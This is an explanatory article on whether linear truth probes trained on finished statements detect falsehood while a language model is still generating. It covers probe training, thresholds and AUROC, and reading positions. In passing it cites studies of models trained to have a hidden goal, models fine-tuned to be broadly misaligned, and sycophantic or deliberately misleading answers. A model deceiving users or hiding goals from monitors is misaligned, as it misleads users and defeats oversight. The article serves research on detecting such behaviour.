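# Whether truth probes trained on complete answers still detect falsehood while a language model is generating

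## What a truth probe is and how it is trained

A truth probe is a small classifier that estimates whether a statement is true from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. The probe has no access to the words themselves or to a list of facts. This approach assumes that a model's internal state differs in some regular way between true and false text, even when both sound equally confident. If so, a probe could, with little computation, flag falsehoods that nobody has time to check by hand. Azaria and Mitchell trained an early example, SAPLMA, in 2023, and other researchers have since built many variants.

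Most of these probes are trained on finished statements. People would like to use them on answers that a model is still writing, to warn readers before they take in a falsehood. Whether a probe also works during generation depends on how the model computes and what the probe learned.

### What a probe has to work with

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each possible next token. To generate an answer, software picks one token using those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text, until it picks a token that marks the end. An answer of 200 tokens therefore passes through 199 unfinished versions. The prefix is the question plus the part of the answer written so far.

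A language model is a stack of layers. At every token position it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which each layer updates. These vectors are called activations, or hidden states. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector. A twenty-token sentence therefore gives 640 vectors to choose from, one per token per layer.

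Each layer contains attention heads, the components that move information between positions. At each position, a head takes a weighted mixture of information from that position and earlier ones. It cannot use later positions, a restriction called causal attention. Some probes use the outputs of individual heads instead of the layer's whole vector. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, searched all 1,024 heads of Llama-2-7B-chat (32 layers with 32 heads each) for the most informative ones.

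### The formula, and a simpler alternative

The usual truth probe is linear:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation vector at one layer and one token position, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h is found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The sigmoid function σ converts w·h + b into a number p between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability that the statement is true. Fitting the probe by logistic regression means choosing w and b so that p is high for true statements and low for false ones. The vector w is then a truth direction, since moving h along it raises p and moving h at right angles to it leaves p unchanged.

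A second method needs no fitting at all. Average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) argue for using this mean-difference direction, a method they call mass-mean probing. They object that logistic regression looks for the boundary that best separates the classes, which may not be perpendicular to the direction along which the model encodes truth. If the model also encodes an unrelated feature along a direction that overlaps with the truth direction, logistic regression will tilt w to cancel the interference. This helps classification on similar data, but w no longer points along the truth direction. The mean difference θ is unaffected as long as the unrelated feature is equally common among true and false statements. The two methods are closely related. If both classes follow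 normal distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, logistic regression finds the direction Σ⁻¹θ.

The choice between mean difference and logistic regression matters more for steering, which means adding a vector to the activations to change what the model writes, than for detection. Marks and Tegmark added each direction to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model shifted towards labelling them "TRUE". A score of 1 means it did so as confidently as for true statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, with training data of city statements and their negations, the mean-difference direction scored 0.85 and logistic regression 0.33, although the two classified about equally well. Inference-time intervention, a method from the same year, also steers a model along directions that probes helped to find. In a comparison in *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), small neural networks performed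 worse than logistic regression, so using a linear probe seems to lose little performance.

### A training run, step by step

To train a probe on claims about where cities are, Marks and Tegmark took cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants and wrote two sentences for each from one template, a true one such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" and a false one naming another country. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true sentences. Otherwise, sentences ending in "China" would be true more often than not, and a probe could score well by detecting the word "China".

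Researchers then feed each sentence to the model and store the activations at the last token, with one vector for each layer under study. The model generates no text during this step, since every word comes from the template. Researchers then fit the probe to the stored vectors and their labels. Poulis and colleagues, who reuse the city sentences, fit on 1,116 of them and hold back 478 for testing. Before fitting, they subtract the average training vector from every h, which lets them drop the constant b.

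The probe must be tested on sentences held back from training, because with 4,096 weights and 1,116 examples, some direction will almost always separate the training sentences perfectly, even if the labels are random. Success on held-back city sentences shows only that the probe has learned something about city sentences. A stricter test is to train the probe on city sentences and test it on a different topic, such as Spanish vocabulary or claims about companies.

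The basic reason for reading the last token is that causal attention lets only the final position draw on the whole statement. At "The city of Chicago is in", the activations cannot depend on a country that has not appeared yet. Marks and Tegmark also found experimental evidence for reading near the end of the statement. They ran LLaMA-2-13B on a prompt containing a true statement about Toronto and stored its activations. Then they ran the same prompt with Chicago in place of Toronto, which made the statement false, and swapped in the stored activations at one position and layer at a time. Swaps at three places moved the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE": the city name, the end of the statement (its last word and the full stop), and the end of the whole prompt, where the model forms its answer. They took the end of the statement as the likely location of a truth signal and read their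 probes at the full stop. When they used the last word instead, the main variation in the activations sometimes reflected which word it was.

Not all probes are trained only on activations at the full stop. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) averages the activations over all tokens of an answer. The full stop is an odd place to train a probe that will later be used in the middle of a sentence. In the largest LLaMA-2 model, a summary of the sentence appeared at the full stop for sentences about cities but not for Spanish vocabulary.

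### Ranking and thresholds

Researchers score probes by accuracy and by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), and the two can give very different results. Accuracy depends on a threshold, the score above which the probe flags an item as false. AUROC, which doesn't require a threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen false item scores as more suspect than a randomly chosen true one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0 is a perfectly inverted one.

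A detector might use 1 − p as its suspicion score, with a threshold of 0.5 that worked well on the training statements. On a new kind of text, four true statements might score 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.28, and four false ones 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40. The false statement scores higher in fifteen of the sixteen pairs of a false and a true statement, which gives an AUROC of 0.94. But no score reaches 0.5, so the detector misses every falsehood and its accuracy is 50%. A threshold of 0.22 would catch all four falsehoods with one false alarm, but finding that threshold requires labelled examples of the new kind of text.

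Common experimental practice can hide this problem. If a test set has equal numbers of true and false statements, subtracting the set's average activation before applying the probe amounts to choosing a new threshold for that set. A monitor checking a single answer has no such average, so it has to use a threshold fixed beforehand.

### Truth, or something that goes along with it

A probe can learn any property that tracks truth in its training set. In a language model, the most obvious candidate is plausibility, because the model is trained to estimate how probable a text is. Marks and Tegmark tested this with a control set of 10,000 passages that make no true or false claim, each ending in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. Probes trained to tell these endings apart did poorly on truth overall. They did well on Spanish vocabulary, where true sentences are also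 more probable, and worse than chance on sets where true sentences are less probable. This can happen with negated sentences. After "The city of Paris is not in", the country the model rates most likely is France, which makes the sentence false. So the truth direction carries something beyond plausibility, at least in short, clean statements. Marks and Tegmark do not explain why the mean-difference direction from the plausibility set was a good steering vector even though it was a poor classifier.

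Their positive evidence is that probes trained only on comparisons of number words ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and the "smaller than" counterparts) classified Spanish vocabulary with over 95% accuracy in the two larger LLaMA-2 models. To test how much of this the wording alone could explain, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on letter and word patterns without using a language model. These classifiers reached 97–99% within the number sets, so a probe's success there is very little evidence that it detects truth. On the transfer to Spanish they fell to 49%, against 97% for the published probes, so these patterns do not explain the transfer, which is the more important result.

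Probes can also fail to transfer to new kinds of statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a mean-difference probe trained only on "larger than" statements was 7% accurate on "smaller than" statements, so it labeled nearly all of them backwards. Training on statements together with their opposites removes much of this problem, because a feature that flips sign between the two sets no longer separates true statements from false ones across the combined data.

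Question answering is harder still. TruthfulQA, a benchmark that Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2022, consists of questions that invite popular misconceptions, so a model that repeats what people commonly say will often answer falsely. It has become a standard dataset for training and testing truth probes. Liu and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe on it and got 82% accuracy on held-back TruthfulQA items, but only 54% on average across eight other datasets, where asking the model whether the answer was correct got 63%. They conclude that the probe overfitted to TruthfulQA, which is probably right. However, they classify with a fixed threshold of zero, so the 54% could also come from a decent direction with a misplaced threshold. Training on more than 40 varied datasets raised accuracy on unfamiliar tasks to about 70%.

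Ying and colleagues found broader transfer among five types of statement: those true by definition, by observation, by logic or within a work of fiction, and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one type worked on the others, but not on answers that a model had changed to please its user. In their view, a model has several truth directions, some general and some narrow, and a probe learns the mix that best fits its training data.

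### Which layer, and why there is a direction at all

What a probe learns can depend on the layer it is trained on. Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe at every layer on plain city sentences. From layer 4 onwards, each was nearly perfect on its own topic. But when "not" was inserted into the same sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they gave practically every false sentence a higher truth score than every true one. A probe would produce this result if it had learned only whether a city and a country belong together. In the middle layers the inversion disappears, and one direction separates true from false for both kinds of sentence. The truth of even a simple sum becomes readable only in later layers. Probes trained on plain city sentences also lose most of their power on claims about how many of five listed cities are in Germany. Testing a single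 layer on a single topic would not reveal these differences.

Language models are not trained to label truth, so we need to explain why they would have a direction that separates true statements from false ones. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that it arises because false statements tend to occur together. In a corpus of news articles, two events from the same article were both marked as not having happened about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that represents one claim as false can therefore predict the next claim better. They tested the idea on a very small transformer trained on pairs of facts, with both facts correct in 99% of the pairs and both random in the rest. The network memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, and a linear separation of true from false appeared abruptly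 at around 7,500. This separation never appeared when every training pair was correct.

"Truth" in that experiment means whatever the training data usually pair with a subject, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their statements also cannot separate truth from common belief. The small network shows one way a model could learn to represent truth, and large models may have learned it differently. Llama 3 8B does, however, behave as the proposal predicts. After two false sentences, the probability that it completed a factual sentence correctly was about four and a half times lower than after true sentences. Steering its activations towards the average for true statements tended to raise that probability again.

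## Why the same words give the same activations, read or generated

A standard language model has no separate mode for writing. The same tokens give the same activations whether the model reads or generates them, apart from small rounding errors. So if a probe trained on complete answers does worse during generation, the cause must be something other than a difference between reading and writing.

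### The argument

The argument begins with causal attention. An attention head computes a score s_ij for how much position i should draw on position j, and turns the scores into weights:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

Before this step, the model sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero because exp(−∞) = 0. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) contains a short proof that extends this to the whole network. The vector that enters the first layer depends only on the token and its position, so later text cannot affect it. Each layer computes its vector at position i from the previous layer's vectors at positions up to i. If later text cannot affect those, it cannot affect the new vector either, and the same reasoning applies to every layer.

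During generation, the model computes no activations for a new token until the software has picked it and fed it back into the model. A generated token therefore enters the network the same way as one a user typed. Random sampling affects which token the software picks, but not how the model processes it.

Ordinary chat software depends on this. At each position, attention heads compute vectors called keys and values, which later positions use. The software caches these vectors so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains that this works because later tokens don't change the hidden states of earlier ones.

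So feeding a generated answer back into the model, along with everything that came before it, should reproduce the activations from generation. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) reports that replaying a model's exact tokens reproduced its probe scores. But both sets of scores came from passes over finished text, so the argument from architecture is stronger evidence.

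An unfinished answer also gives the same activations whether the model reads it or generates it. When a model reads a finished sentence during probe training, it computes a vector at the end of every prefix, and researchers keep only the last one.

### Ways to break the match

The match requires identical tokens, and an experimenter can easily change them by accident. Chat models, for example, receive special markers around each turn, while many probes are trained on bare sentences. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained probes on 800 true and 800 false statements as raw text, then tested them on other statements inside a chat template. In Qwen 3 8B, the AUROC was 0.99 at the layer they used. In Llama 3.3 70B, it was 0.92 at layer 56, but at layers 24 to 30 the probes did no better than chance. The template also shifted the scores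 overall, so they report differences between scores instead of raw values. A monitor with a threshold chosen on raw text would raise too many or too few alarms in a chat template.

Earlier turns of a conversation matter for the same reason. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe on a model's first answer, froze the probe, and tracked its readings after the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the readings moved with the answer the model kept.

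If researchers save an answer as text and then convert it back into tokens (retokenisation), the model may read a different sequence, because the same text can often be split in several ways. A model might generate "Toronto" as "Tor" and "onto", although the tokeniser would use a single token for it. Saving the token numbers avoids this.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a replay of the answer may leave that reasoning out. Some of the probe scores in *Telling FIBS* (2026) come from answers with the reasoning removed and the question "Did you respond truthfully?" added at the end. In this setting, the probes reached an AUROC between 0.90 and 1.00 on five of eight models that researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. But the activations they scored never occurred while the models were answering, so the result is not evidence of how well the probes work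 during generation.

Because of rounding, even a careful replay can give slightly different activations. Models often run in BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits, and processing many tokens at once changes the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. In *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026), keys and values from a single parallel pass differed by about 1% from those computed one token at a time. This could move a score near the threshold to the other side, but it is unlikely to make a good probe poor. The errors also can't grow by changing which words come next, because the replay fixes every word.

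The model in that paper is also an exception to the argument, because it passes a hidden state from each generated token to the next position, along with the token itself. Tokens alone therefore do not determine its activations, and an ordinary replay gives the wrong ones. The researchers recovered the keys and values to within about 1.2% by using three passes that feed hidden states forward. The argument holds for standard language models, in which the chosen token is the only new information passed from one step to the next.

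Finally, the replay has to use the same network. If someone steers the model during generation, or loads an adapter (a small set of extra weights that changes its behaviour), a replay without the same steering or adapter gives different activations. Fine-tuning can also move the truth direction. Sturgeon and colleagues compared probes trained on Llama 3.3 70B before and after fine-tuning that made it broadly misaligned. The cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.58, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. An old probe may still be useful after such a change, since probes from the original models showed the same shift in what the fine-tuned models represented as true, or a larger one.

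### Three differences that remain

An experimenter can avoid nearly all of these problems by saving the exact tokens and running the same model in the same way. The probe's training data would still differ from a live answer in how much of the answer exists, who wrote it, and why it is false.

During generation, a probe trained on complete answers has to classify activations from the middle of a statement. The word that makes the statement true or false may not have appeared yet, and the activations may differ for reasons unrelated to truth.

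Authorship by itself has no effect on the activations. If a person typed exactly what a model would have written, in the same context, the activations would be identical. Authorship matters for probes because people and models tend to write different things. A template can pair Chicago with any country in a list, whereas a model's own mistakes are usually ones it rates as probable, so a probe's training data may contain nothing like them if its errors are synthetic.

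The reason a model writes a falsehood can also affect its activations. A model might write that Chicago is in Canada because it learned a wrong association, or because it is following instructions to mislead the user. The sentence is the same in both cases, but the tokens before it differ, so the activations at its last word can differ too. If training gave the model a tendency to mislead users, the difference could be in the weights instead of the preceding tokens.

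### Judging answers and producing them

The generation-discrimination gap is a separate finding, that a model judges answers better than it produces them. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, measured it from text outputs, not activations. They fine-tuned models both to answer questions and to state whether an answer contains flaws. They measured generation as the average quality of a single sampled answer, and discrimination as the average quality of whichever of two sampled answers the model rated less likely to be flawed. The gap is the discrimination score minus the generation score.

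Unlike measuring how often the model's verdicts are correct, this method needs no threshold. It also gives no credit for merely recognising which questions are hard, because both answers belong to the same question. Saunders and colleagues consistently found a positive gap on tasks such as summarising passages and adding six-digit numbers, except where a model couldn't do the task at all.

A model can be better at judging answers than at producing them even if there is no difference between reading and writing. To produce a good answer, it has to give enough probability to each token before the later ones exist, whereas to judge an answer, it can use the whole text and only has to produce a yes or a no. *Truth Forest* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) treats this gap and the mismatch in where probes read as one problem, but either could exist without the other. For example, a probe could work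 well on every prefix even though the model was much better at judging than at answering.

### 83% and 30%

People often cite two figures from *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that models represent far more truth than they express. On TruthfulQA, a probe on LLaMA-7B was 83.3% accurate, while only about 30% of the model's answers were truthful. The paper gives the difference as "a full 40%", although these figures are about 53 points apart.

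The 83.3% accuracy comes from classifying answers that the benchmark supplies as true or false. Li and colleagues fed the model 5,918 question-answer pairs, read the activations at the last token, and trained a probe on each attention head using four fifths of the pairs. The best probe classified 83.3% of the remaining fifth correctly. Random guessing would score 50%, and calling every answer false would score about 56%, since each question has on average 3.2 true answers and 4.1 false ones.

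For the lower figure, the model wrote its own answers, and two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 judged whether each was true and whether it was informative. By this measure, 31.6% were true, and the combined score for truth and informativeness was 30.5%. This task has no chance baseline like the probe's 50%, because the model isn't choosing between two options. It could get a perfect truth score by always replying "I have no comment", so Li and colleagues also count informativeness. Low scores are also partly due to the benchmark's questions, which are designed to invite misconceptions.

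TruthfulQA has a multiple-choice version that is closer to the probe's task. A model gets a question right if it gives the true option a higher probability than any false one, and LLaMA-7B did this 25.7% of the time. With one true option and about four false ones, guessing would give around 20%. If the probe's scores for true and false answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, and these don't depend on the question, a probe with 83.3% accuracy would put the true option first about 77% of the time. This rough calculation suggests that a large difference would remain on a matched task.

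Part of that difference could come from training, because the probe learned from more than 4,000 labelled TruthfulQA answers. When Li and colleagues put examples from the benchmark into the model's prompt, the combined score rose from 30.5% to 49.5%. The 83.3% comes from probing supplied answers at their end, so it is not evidence of how well a probe detects falsehoods as the model writes them.

### Why probes and outputs disagree

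Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, made a fairer comparison by giving the probe and the model the same two candidate answers. The output method, querying, picks the answer the model gives the higher probability. The probe method picks the answer a linear probe rates more likely to be correct. A third method uses a weighted average of the two probabilities. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy in each case. They tested two older models on the datasets BoolQ (yes-no questions from web searches), SciQ (science exam questions) and CREAK (true and false claims).

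| Dataset | Model | Query (%) | Probe (%) | Both combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | no gain |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | no gain |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The probe was more accurate than the model's output every time, though often only slightly. Liu and colleagues propose three explanations for the disagreements between them. In confabulation, the output is confident and wrong while the probe is uncertain. In heterogeneity, the probe and the output are each better on different questions. In "deception" (their quotation marks), the output is confidently wrong while the probe is confidently right. They don't claim that the models intended to deceive anyone.

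Most disagreements were of the first two kinds. On BoolQ and SciQ, the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, which explains why combining them could help. Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often it was right. "Deception" was common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many confident errors. CREAK is weak evidence because querying did barely better than guessing there, and Liu and colleagues suspect that a better prompt would change the results. After they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its outputs beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but lost by 1.7 on BoolQ.

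A later study makes it harder to attribute the whole gap to calibration. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three newer models, and added the correct answer if it was not among them. They scored each method by the share of correct-incorrect answer pairs in which it ranked the correct answer higher. Asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Ranking by these probabilities got three of eight pairs right, asking the model whether each answer was true got five, and the probe got all eight.

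For every combination of model and question type, the probe ranked answers better than any method based on outputs. Its relative advantage averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Better calibration alone can't produce this result, because rescaling confidence doesn't change the order of the answers to a question. But the probe had labelled training examples that the other methods lacked. Asking the model whether an answer was true worked better than using the answer's probability, so there was a generation-discrimination gap in the outputs too.

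A probe that ranks answers well can still fail as a detector. In the Volvo example, the probe gave its highest score, 0.465, to a correct answer, so a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected every candidate. Choosing the highest-scoring of the 1,000 samples raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, partly because all the samples were wrong for 56% of the questions. Gekhman and colleagues trained and tested their probe mostly on the model's own answers, which removes much of the difference in authorship, but they applied the probe only to complete answers.

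## When an unfinished answer can be recognised as false

Suppose a model has written "The capital of Australia is" and its next word will be "Sydney". The text contains no false statement yet, so a truth probe should not flag "is" if a flag means that the text is already false. It should flag "is" if a flag means that a false statement is coming, or that the word will be part of one.

### Three possible targets

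A probe that reads an unfinished answer could have any of these targets:

- whether the prefix already states something false
- whether the finished answer will be false
- whether the current token belongs to a false claim

At the end of a one-sentence answer, all the candidate targets normally give the same label, so a complete-answer probe's training labels don't determine which target it has learned. The labels can differ in the middle of an answer, and in answers that make more than one claim. In the example below, the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.6 as the next word and Sydney 0.4. The software randomly picks Sydney, and the model never corrects the mistake.

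| Text so far | Already states something false? | Probability that the finished answer is false | Last word belongs to a false claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is | No | 0.4 | Yes |
| The capital of Australia is Sydney | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| The capital of Australia is Sydney, which has a famous opera house | Yes | 1 | No |

The "Yes" in the first row can be assigned only in hindsight. If the software had picked Canberra, "is" would have been part of a true claim, even though the activations at "is" would have been the same. Labelling only the details that can be wrong, such as names, mostly avoids this problem. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), for example, takes this approach.

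Predicting whether the finished answer will be false also becomes less useful as answers get longer. If an answer makes 20 claims and each has an independent 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A probe that output this number at the start would not show the reader which claim to check.

### The probability that the finished answer will be false

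Let q_t be the probability that the finished answer is false, given its prefix after t tokens:

q_t = P(finished answer is false | prefix after t tokens)

As the answer grows, q_t changes, but it has to change in a consistent way. It must equal the average of the values it could take one token later, weighted by how likely each next token is:

q_t = Σ_v P(v | prefix) · q_(t+1)(prefix + v) = E[q_(t+1)]

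Here v runs over all possible next tokens. If we treat each city in the example as one token, q is 0 after Canberra and 1 after Sydney, so before the city it must be 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. If the prefix already implied that q would be higher on average one token later, the current value would be too low. Mathematicians call a sequence a martingale when its expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value.

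The consistency condition alone does not determine q, since a probe that always output 0.3 would satisfy it and be useless. Once the answer is complete, q must also be 1 if the answer is false and 0 if it is true. All earlier values then follow by working backwards. Training losses can use both requirements.

Before the city token is sampled, no probe can recognise the answer as false, because it could still turn out to be true. A probe can still estimate the risk. Its best possible output at "is" is 0.4, the probability that the model will sample a wrong city. The average squared error is then 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Once the city token has been sampled, the squared error could be zero.

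This also limits the AUROC that a probe can reach before an answer begins. Suppose half the questions in a test set have q = 0.2 and the other half have q = 0.8, with one sampled answer to each. A probe that output q exactly would have an AUROC of 0.80, because some answers to the low-q questions would be false and some answers to the high-q questions would be true. No probe could do better from the prompt alone. If all the answers in the test set were sampled for the same question, they would all get the same score and the AUROC would be 0.5.

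### Who continues the text

The value of q_t depends on who or what writes the rest of the answer. With ordinary sampling, q after "The capital of Australia is" is 0.4. Under greedy decoding, where the software always picks the most probable token, the next word will certainly be Canberra, so q is 0. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which lowers q to about 0.31. If a geography teacher finishes the answer instead, q is presumably close to 0.

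The prefix and its activations are identical in all four cases, so a probe that is perfectly calibrated for one of them is wrong for the others. This affects probes trained on answers cut short, each with the label of the full answer, as in the Random Peek method. Such a probe learns how often whoever wrote the training answers goes on to make a mistake from that point. If people wrote them, it learns the rate for people.

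Under greedy decoding, the prompt determines the whole answer, so q is already 0 or 1 before the model has written a word. A probe at the end of the prompt could in principle be perfect. In practice, it would have to predict the result of all the remaining computation, which would be hard to do with a single weighted sum.

More text can't make the best possible forecast of correctness worse on average, because the longer prefix contains the shorter one. Real probes don't have this guarantee because they read one vector at a time, and the vector at a later token may carry less information about correctness that a linear probe can use.

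### Corrections, negations and hedges

In the example, the model never corrected itself. Suppose instead that after writing "Sydney", it adds "sorry, Canberra" a quarter of the time. If the grader accepts corrections, q is 0.75 after "Sydney" and 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 before the city. If the grader marks an answer as false whenever it contains a false statement, the values stay at 1 and 0.4. The definition of q_t must therefore specify a grading rule as well as a writer.

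Even without a correction, later words can change what the earlier ones meant. "The capital of Australia is Sydney's old rival, Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney, according to a common misconception" are both true, but they begin with the same words as the false statement "The capital of Australia is Sydney". At "Sydney", q should be slightly below 1, depending on how often the model continues in such a way. An earlier negation is easier to handle because the activations at "Sydney" can already reflect it. After "It is a myth that the capital of Australia is", the word "Sydney" should lower q. A probe that has learned only whether Sydney and Australia go together would raise its score instead, much as the early-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues failed on sentences with "not".

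Hedges are mainly a problem for the grader. "I think it's Sydney, but I'm not sure" contains a wrong answer and an accurate statement of doubt. The grader has to decide whether to count it as false, and the probe's labels will reflect that decision.

These cases suggest a stricter definition, under which a prefix is already false only if q_t is 1 no matter who continues the text. If the grader marks an answer false for containing any false statement, "The capital of Australia is Sydney." meets this definition at the full stop. If the grader accepts corrections, almost no prefix meets it until the answer has ended, because a writer can still retract a false statement.

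In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) define the exact answer tokens as those that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct, disregarding any text generated afterwards. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the exact answer is "Hartford". They generally grade an answer as correct if it contains the right answer and no listed wrong answer comes before it, so when the options are known in advance, an answer that names a wrong one and then corrects itself counts as false.

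### Before the answer, at the answer and at the end

Orgad and colleagues also made the most detailed comparison of reading positions. Four models, two versions each of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, answered questions from ten datasets in free text under greedy decoding. The researchers then trained a separate logistic-regression probe for every position and layer to predict whether each answer was correct. For each position, they chose the layer that performed best on validation data.

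The table gives AUROC on three of the datasets: TriviaQA (trivia questions), Winobias (deciding which of two people a pronoun refers to) and Math (arithmetic problems). "Exact answer" means the last token of the exact answer.

| Model | Dataset | End of question | Exact answer | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Winobias | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
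| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Math | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Winobias | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Math | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

The averages are 0.77 at the end of the question, 0.90 at the exact answer and 0.79 at the last token. So a probe at the end of a complete answer did barely better than one applied before the answer began. For Mistral on TriviaQA it did worse, even though the last position can draw on everything the earlier ones can. The likely reason is that by the end of a long answer, the model's activations mostly represent other things. Generating the end of a sentence about iconic cities doesn't particularly require a signal about "Hartford".

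In nearly all their models and datasets, Orgad and colleagues found that the probes' signal was strong immediately after the prompt, weakened as the model wrote its opening words, peaked at the exact answer, then fell and partly recovered towards the end. Probes worked about equally well on the last token of the exact answer and the token after it, but worse on the answer's first token and the token just before that. This is roughly what one would expect if an answer such as a name becomes recognisable as wrong only once the model has written all of it.

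However, sampling can't explain the jump from 0.77 to 0.90, because these answers came from greedy decoding. The prompt had already determined whether each answer would be right. By the exact answer, the model had done more computation and the probe could read activations that depend on the particular answer. With ordinary sampling, the difference between the positions would probably be larger, because chance would add to the uncertainty before the answer.

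The 0.90 is also difficult to achieve during generation, because it depends on locating the exact answer. Orgad and colleagues did this with the finished text. They searched it for the known correct answer, and where that failed, they asked Mistral-7B-Instruct to extract the short answer from the long one, in up to five attempts. They dropped questions where this also failed. A live monitor would have to identify the exact answer as each token arrives, without the correct answer or the rest of the text.

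Simpler methods also work better when they use only the exact answer. One baseline scores an answer by the lowest output score among its tokens. Restricting this baseline to the exact answer raised its AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.63 to 0.75 for Mistral and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Llama. Part of the benefit therefore comes from leaving out irrelevant words, which would help almost any detector.

*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) proposes that probes can find a signal in more than one place because information about correctness reaches them by two routes, one that depends on the question and another that comes from the generated answer itself. The researchers tested this on 12 models and four question-answering datasets by blocking attention to the key words of the question and measuring how the probe's predictions changed. A prediction that stays the same when attention is blocked must be based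 on the answer. The two routes could correspond to the two peaks that Orgad and colleagues found, although a probe at the exact answer can use both.

### What a probe can learn from the question alone

A probe at the end of the prompt can only rank questions by risk, and it can do that without any information about the answer the model will give. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, tested this on TruthfulQA with Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model. They generated one greedy answer to each question, had a fine-tuned GPT-3 model judge whether it was truthful, and trained probes on half the questions to predict the verdict from the question's activations. The best layer reached a weighted F1 score of about 65%, compared with roughly 50% for random guessing. (F1 combines how many of the items a probe flags are right with how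 many it finds.)

Joshi and colleagues then applied the probe at successive points in the prompt. It did no better than guessing on the fixed instruction that preceded every question, but improved as more of the question appeared. They suggest that the model picks up on the question's style or on false assumptions in it, which seems plausible for TruthfulQA. Topic alone doesn't explain the result, since the probe did better than guessing within five of the six largest categories.

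Kossen and colleagues compared reading positions for a different target. In *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), they trained probes to predict how much a model's answers to a question vary in meaning. To measure this, they sampled ten answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. Probes near the end of short answers predicted whether this entropy was high or low with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. Probes at the last token of the prompt did only slightly worse. With answers of about 100 characters instead of 15, both positions still worked in two 70-billion-parameter models.

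This doesn't show that falsehood is nearly as easy to detect before an answer as after it, because semantic entropy is a property of the question and the model, and stays the same whichever answer the model gives. Reading the answer should therefore add little to a probe's estimate of entropy. Entropy also doesn't depend on which answer is correct. If the model answers Canberra with probability 0.6 and Sydney with probability 0.4, the entropy is 0.67. Swapping the two probabilities leaves it at 0.67, but q, the probability of a false answer, rises from 0.4 to 0.6. A model that always answered Sydney would have an entropy of 0 and a q of 1.

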